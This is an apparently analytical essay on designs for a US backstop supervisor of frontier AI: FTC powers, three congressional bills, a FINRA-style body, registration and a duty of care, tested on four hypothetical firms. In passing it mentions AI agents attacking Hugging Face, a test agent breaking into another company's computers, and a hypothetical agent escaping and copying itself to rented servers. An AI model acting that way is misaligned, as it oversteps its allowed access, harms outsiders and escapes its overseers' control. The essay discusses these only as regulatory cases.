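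In the meantime, federal officials have improvised. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. No AI-specific statute set out what evidence officials needed or how the companies could appeal.

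### The Federal Trade Commission as a catch-all

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is the closest thing the country has to a backstop supervisor. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy, with exceptions that include banks, telephone companies acting as common carriers and most non-profit organisations. Nearly every company that sells AI is therefore within the FTC's perimeter, whatever its size.

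A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A companion app that falsely tells parents it blocks sexual messages is deceptive. If the app makes no such claim and sends children sexual messages, the FTC would have to prove that the practice is unfair, which is harder. The commission and the courts settle doubtful cases one at a time.

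The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about their companion chatbots. It asked how they tested for harm to children, how they made money from users' engagement and what they told parents. The FTC can use the answers to write a report or decide whom to investigate, but the study does not require anyone to change a product. For an earlier study, the FTC sent orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

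The FTC's approach to AI also changes with its leadership. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed fake customer reviews, on the theory that supplying such a tool was itself unlawful. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set aside the resulting order and concluded that its complaint had not met the law's requirements. Developers whose customers misuse their models therefore face less legal risk under Section 5 than they did in 2024. In the same month, President Trump told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers, which could turn Section 5's catch-all power into a limit on other regulators.

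By winning or settling a case, the FTC can stop a practice, and it has made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, and nobody needs its permission to release a model. Courts, Congress and the president oversee it, and the president can now remove commissioners at will after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas rejects the FTC as a supervisor for AI because of its political baggage and entrenched culture. The FTC's dependence on harm that has already happened seems a more serious weakness, since some dangers arise before a product has customers.

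### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals aimed at the most advanced models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has the longest public record. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, seven weeks after publishing a 269-page discussion draft on AI policy, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later. Obernolte is not formally on the new bill. The details below come from the July text, and the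 revision may change some of them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a company would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the regulator of critical safety incidents. A developer is "large" if it also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, counting affiliates. It would have to register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed private "independent verification organisation".

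The revenue threshold for large developers is much lower than the $500 million a year in California's SB 53. A company that had raised billions from investors but sold little would probably meet this lower threshold, although one that sold nothing would not.

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would update the thresholds, but could only raise them. The bill requires the official to choose the levels that best capture developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in algorithms. Those improvements let companies build an equally capable model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations proved dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover its developer.

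The regulator would receive more information than California does, because the July bill lists "loss of control" of a model as an incident in its own right. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which did not meet SB 53's threshold. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, then challenge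 it in the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order.

The private assessors would apply a vaguer test, judging whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a very small chance of an engineered epidemic. There is no accepted method for making that comparison, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

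Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than the FRONTIER Act by creating a licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues regard this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act relies on private verification organisations to do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models against government safety standards before a company released them or used them internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would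 in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders.

Maloy is a Republican, and SAFE is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage, or around December 2028 if Congress passed the bill in June 2027.

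### A self-regulatory body on the FINRA model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American firms that trade securities for customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. Almost all of these firms need to be FINRA members to do business.

The idea of copying FINRA for AI spread quickly in 2026. Google proposed a body with FINRA's structure in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he wanted one running by the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. In early December, with no such body in place, a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December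 to hire external safety auditors.

Thomas's April proposal for an AI version of FINRA is the most detailed. Membership would be compulsory for any entity "maintaining" a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A government supervisor built from CAISI would control that threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. It could also name companies that had plainly arranged their business to avoid the rules. Thomas would not let members make these decisions because incumbents would gain from setting the boundary to suit themselves.

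The body's examiners would audit how members choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Every model would have to pass safety tests before use, including models used only internally. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would impose suspensions and substantial fines. A member could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

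Developers would elect some of the board's governors, but independent governors would outnumber them by two or three, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. To keep the members from settling for one weak set of rules, the supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. A charge on companies that provide computing power would pay for the arrangement.

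Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but argues that it never does. Skilled AI engineers cost around $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites FINRA's history to argue against copying it for AI. In 1934, Congress gave stock exchanges wide authority to regulate themselves, with the SEC as a backstop. In 1975, after the exchanges had fallen short, Congress gave the SEC more control over their rules and discipline. Cato expects the same shift toward government control in AI, because a body that could block a release would have power over billions of dollars of investment.

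Under the Constitution, Congress generally cannot give coercive power to a private body unless public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits. A private supervisor would probably need similar review before it could block an AI model. Each added layer of review would strengthen the supervisor's legal position but slow its decisions, and speed is a main reason for having one.

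Cato instead proposes several smaller private bodies, each overseen by an agency that already knows the subject. One for cyberattacks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would define which models are dangerous enough to cover and set minimum tests. Government agencies would either make any decision to punish a company or stop a release themselves, or promptly review it before it took effect.

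This division makes sense for known dangers, but it could recreate the gap that a backstop is supposed to close. An agent that escapes during a test and copies itself to rented computers might break no security system and involve no pathogen, so neither body would clearly be responsible for it. A company whose model raised several risks would also have to satisfy several bodies, and might look for the most lenient one where their subjects overlapped, a danger that Cato acknowledges.

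Thomas's plan is the better backstop because one supervisor would be responsible for every frontier developer. Cato's constitutional objection is still relevant, though. Thomas would already have the supervisor approve every rule, so the private body would only draft rules, conduct examinations and pay good salaries. Those tasks may be enough to justify the body, but it would be much less independent than the term "self-regulatory" implies.

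### Registration and licensed private bodies

Registration would require less of developers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, renews a proposal she made in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly to require anyone deploying a frontier model in a country to register it with the government first. They suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model at the time. The threshold marked the point beyond which officials did not know what models existed, not an estimate of where danger begins.

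The developer would disclose the model's size, the data and computing power used to build it, the tests run on it, and what the developer knew about its abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any tests. Only the government would see the disclosures, which could include trade secrets, and it could penalise the developer if they were false or incomplete.

Business customers would enforce the scheme by checking that a model was registered before buying it, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend registrations, and law-abiding customers would have to stop using the models. That is a strong power for a registration scheme that otherwise only collects information, and Hadfield's article leaves open how it would work technically. Software might have to check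 a model's status every time someone used it.

The method depends on a sale. Hadfield leaves open whether the rule should apply when a business uses a model only internally. A hobbyist who downloads weights for free would not be a commercial buyer.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary supervision. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. The private bodies could differ in cost, methods and technical standards, and the government would oversee them to prevent a race to the bottom.

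Supervision would be voluntary. A developer that declined it would remain exposed to ordinary lawsuits, so the scheme would attract companies that fear being sued. A small firm with few assets has less to lose from a lawsuit, and a developer in another country may be hard to sue. The scheme would therefore be weakest as a backstop for the companies that nobody else supervises.

Developers who publish weights are a further difficulty for Ball's proposal. They have the most to gain from protection against claims over misuse because they cannot monitor how people use their models, but for the same reason they can promise less. Ball says the solution is unclear, though in 2025 he thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk.

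The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations resemble this idea but are compulsory. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, praised the bill for creating a "competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Competition could improve testing methods, but it could also reward lenience because the developer chooses the assessor. The July text partly guards against lenience by requiring the regulator to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified fell short, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

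### A general duty of care

British workplace safety law offers a model for a broader approach. Before 1974, separate statutes covered factories, mines, shops and other workplaces, leaving millions of workers uncovered. The Health and Safety at Work Act instead placed general duties on every employer. Section 3 requires employers to run their business so that, as far as reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside the workforce to health or safety risks.

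The Health and Safety Executive enforces the Act with local councils and other bodies. Its inspectors can enter premises and demand documents. If they believe an activity involves a risk of serious injury, they can order the employer to stop it, and the employer can appeal to a tribunal. A prosecuted employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

A general duty of care for AI could require anyone who develops, supplies or uses an AI system in the course of business to take reasonably practicable steps to avoid causing serious harm to others. One regulator would enforce it and publish guidance for different kinds of companies. Australia's digital duty of care and the duties in Canada's Bill C-34 work similarly but are narrower, because they apply to online services and chatbots. The general duty would be based on conduct, so it would apply whether or not a company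 has users.

### Four firms under four designs

Four hypothetical companies show how the designs differ. The first is a laboratory with 40 staff that trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and publishes the weights for free on its own website. People outside the laboratory have used the model to make sexual images of real people.

The second company has 12 staff and offers a companion app with 300,000 users. The app runs on a model rented from a larger company and has encouraged lonely teenagers to stop seeing their friends.

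The third is a supplier that sells access to its models to other businesses and has no consumer product. It trains models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Over three years it has had $9 billion in revenue and spent $15 billion on AI development. One customer's users have gotten help with cyberattacks.

The fourth is a trading firm that trained a general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to write its software and do its research. Nobody outside the firm can use it. Over three years the firm has had $6 billion in revenue and spent $1.2 billion on AI. During a test, one of its agents broke into another company's computers.

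The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act for the federal proposals, Thomas's design for the self-regulatory body, and the conduct-based duty described above.

| Firm | FTC's general power | Federal proposals | Compulsory self-regulatory body | General duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory releasing weights | Covered if run for profit, but hard to reach for other people's misuse | Outside: model is below the threshold | Not a member, though businesses deploying its model may have duties | Covered: must reduce foreseeable misuse before release |
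| Companion app | Covered: false claims and unfair treatment of children | Outside: trains no frontier model | Not a member | Covered: must assess risks to teenagers |
| Supplier to businesses | Covered mainly for false claims to customers | Covered in the top tier, with continuing assessment | Member: models tested before release | Covered: must maintain safeguards against misuse |
| Trading firm with internal model | Possible case after the break-in, little supervision before | Covered as a large developer, including for internal use | Member: internal models tested too | Covered: must contain its agents |

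The companion app is outside two of the four designs, but legislators have other ways to reach it. California already regulates such apps as products. In June, Schiff and a Republican senator, John Curtis, proposed a federal bill that would require guardrails and parental settings on chatbots (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). The laboratory is harder to cover, because its product is a file and the people who cause harm with it are strangers to the laboratory. If its next model used six times as much computing power, the July FRONTIER Act would cover the laboratory, but only in the lowest tier. It would have to publish a report and notify the regulator of incidents, but would not need a safety framework.

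The three federal proposals would treat the trading firm differently. The SAFE AI draft would have evaluators test its model before the firm used it. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so it would not affect the firm, which never releases anything. Thomas's body would include the firm, with the odd result that a trading company could vote on rules for AI laboratories.

The answer could be different if the trading firm had downloaded a model instead of training one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the firm would probably not be a developer, because it would not have used enough computing power itself. Thomas's word "maintaining" might still cover it. A duty of care would cover the firm, but could require less of it because someone else made the model.

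### Vague duties and small companies

A duty to take reasonable steps is vague about what a company must do. Workplace law is vague in the same way, but employers manage because they can consult decades of guidance, court decisions and industry practice. AI developers have much less to consult. The 40-person laboratory would not know whether it had to filter its training data, test for misuse or refrain from publishing, and might find out only in court.

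A computing threshold is much clearer than a general duty, but it places no duties on a laboratory below it, even if the laboratory's model turns out to be dangerous. A regulator could narrow the general duty by publishing specific rules for common cases. A developer that followed them would have a good defence, and the general duty would apply to whatever the rules had not foreseen.

Compliance costs would also weigh more heavily on small companies. An annual audit costing $200,000 would hardly affect the supplier, but the companion app's maker might have to give up an employee to pay for it. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defended the FRONTIER Act partly on this ground, saying that it tied coverage to substantial spending on AI and spared smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. Hadfield thinks that disclosure to a registry should not be a major burden for developers of any size.

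Thresholds work well where danger grows with spending, but not for a companion app, which can harm its users on a tiny budget. A duty of care can allow for a company's size by requiring only what is reasonably practicable. But for a product aimed at lonely teenagers, some precautions, such as responding appropriately when a user talks about suicide, should apply whatever the company can afford.

### Industry influence

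The companies that know most about AI have a strong stake in how it is regulated. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably an obstacle to stopping a dangerous model (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

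The July FRONTIER Act used the same figures to define catastrophic risk, so the figures alone do not prove that the draft was unusually weak. The Act also made its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Still, the episode shows how a company can shape a law before any regulator exists, and the public may not find out unless someone leaks the draft.

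A private body would give companies a permanent route to the same influence. To counter this, Thomas proposes a board with an independent majority, where each new independent governor needs the support of both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. This would keep out people the industry considers ignorant, but also some it considers too strict. The FRONTIER Act instead requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry and calls for Congress's auditors to report on them every year.

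Government testing would avoid much of this problem. Commenting on one framework for federal oversight, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors could. This is a good argument while the number of laboratories stays small, but it becomes weaker if CAISI cannot hire the people it needs.

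### Overlap and state laws

A new supervisor would oversee companies that existing regulators also oversee. The FTC, for example, could already act against false claims about a developer's safeguards. With this overlap, a company may have to explain the same incident several times. But regulators can miss problems, as AIG's savings-bank supervisor did, and overlap gives another regulator a chance to catch them.

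The sharpest US dispute has been over state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state AI laws would make it do more harm than good. The July bill narrowed the override to catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and preserved laws that protect minors or regulate particular uses, but it would still have displaced much of California's SB 53. The current proposals leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer could have to report the same incident to both California and the federal government. SB 53 partly solves this by letting California's emergency office accept reports made under an equivalent federal law.

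### Free speech

Rules on what models may output, or on whether companies may publish them, raise free speech questions in the United States. The Cato Institute said the discussion draft's implications for free expression need closer study. A requirement to get a licence before publishing model weights is especially open to challenge, because American courts have treated computer code as speech and are very suspicious of rules that require permission to speak.

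The Supreme Court set out the safeguards that systems of prior restraint need in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must bear the burden of proof, any restraint before a court ruling must be brief, and the ruling must come quickly. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have some of these features, since they expire and the Secretary has to justify them. But the developer would have to request the hearing, whereas *Freedman* required the censor to go to court.

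Much of a backstop supervisor's work would have little to do with speech. Requiring the trading firm to secure the computers where it tests agents restricts its conduct rather than its opinions. The duty of care is more vulnerable to a legal challenge over speech when a regulator uses it against lawful conversation, as it might with the companion app. It would be easier to defend if it covered design features such as age checks and memory. Members of Congress have also disagreed about how to enforce broad child safety bills and how those bills should relate to state law, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

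### Whether any supervisor could act in time

A new agency could take years to set up. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to pass government tests before release could be enforced only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to examine every frontier model. If testing took four months and developers released models every three months, officials would have to delay finished models or let some through untested.

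Thomas suggests starting without a new statute. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The developers would draft testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that did not follow them. This could begin quickly, but it would have little influence over the laboratory or the trading firm, which may never sell anything to the government.

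To allow quick action, the SAFE AI draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers 18 months before most of its other measures begin. During that time, the Secretary could halt a model but would not yet have the Act's evaluators inside the companies. If the trading firm's agent escaped again and the firm did not disclose it, officials might not know they needed to act.
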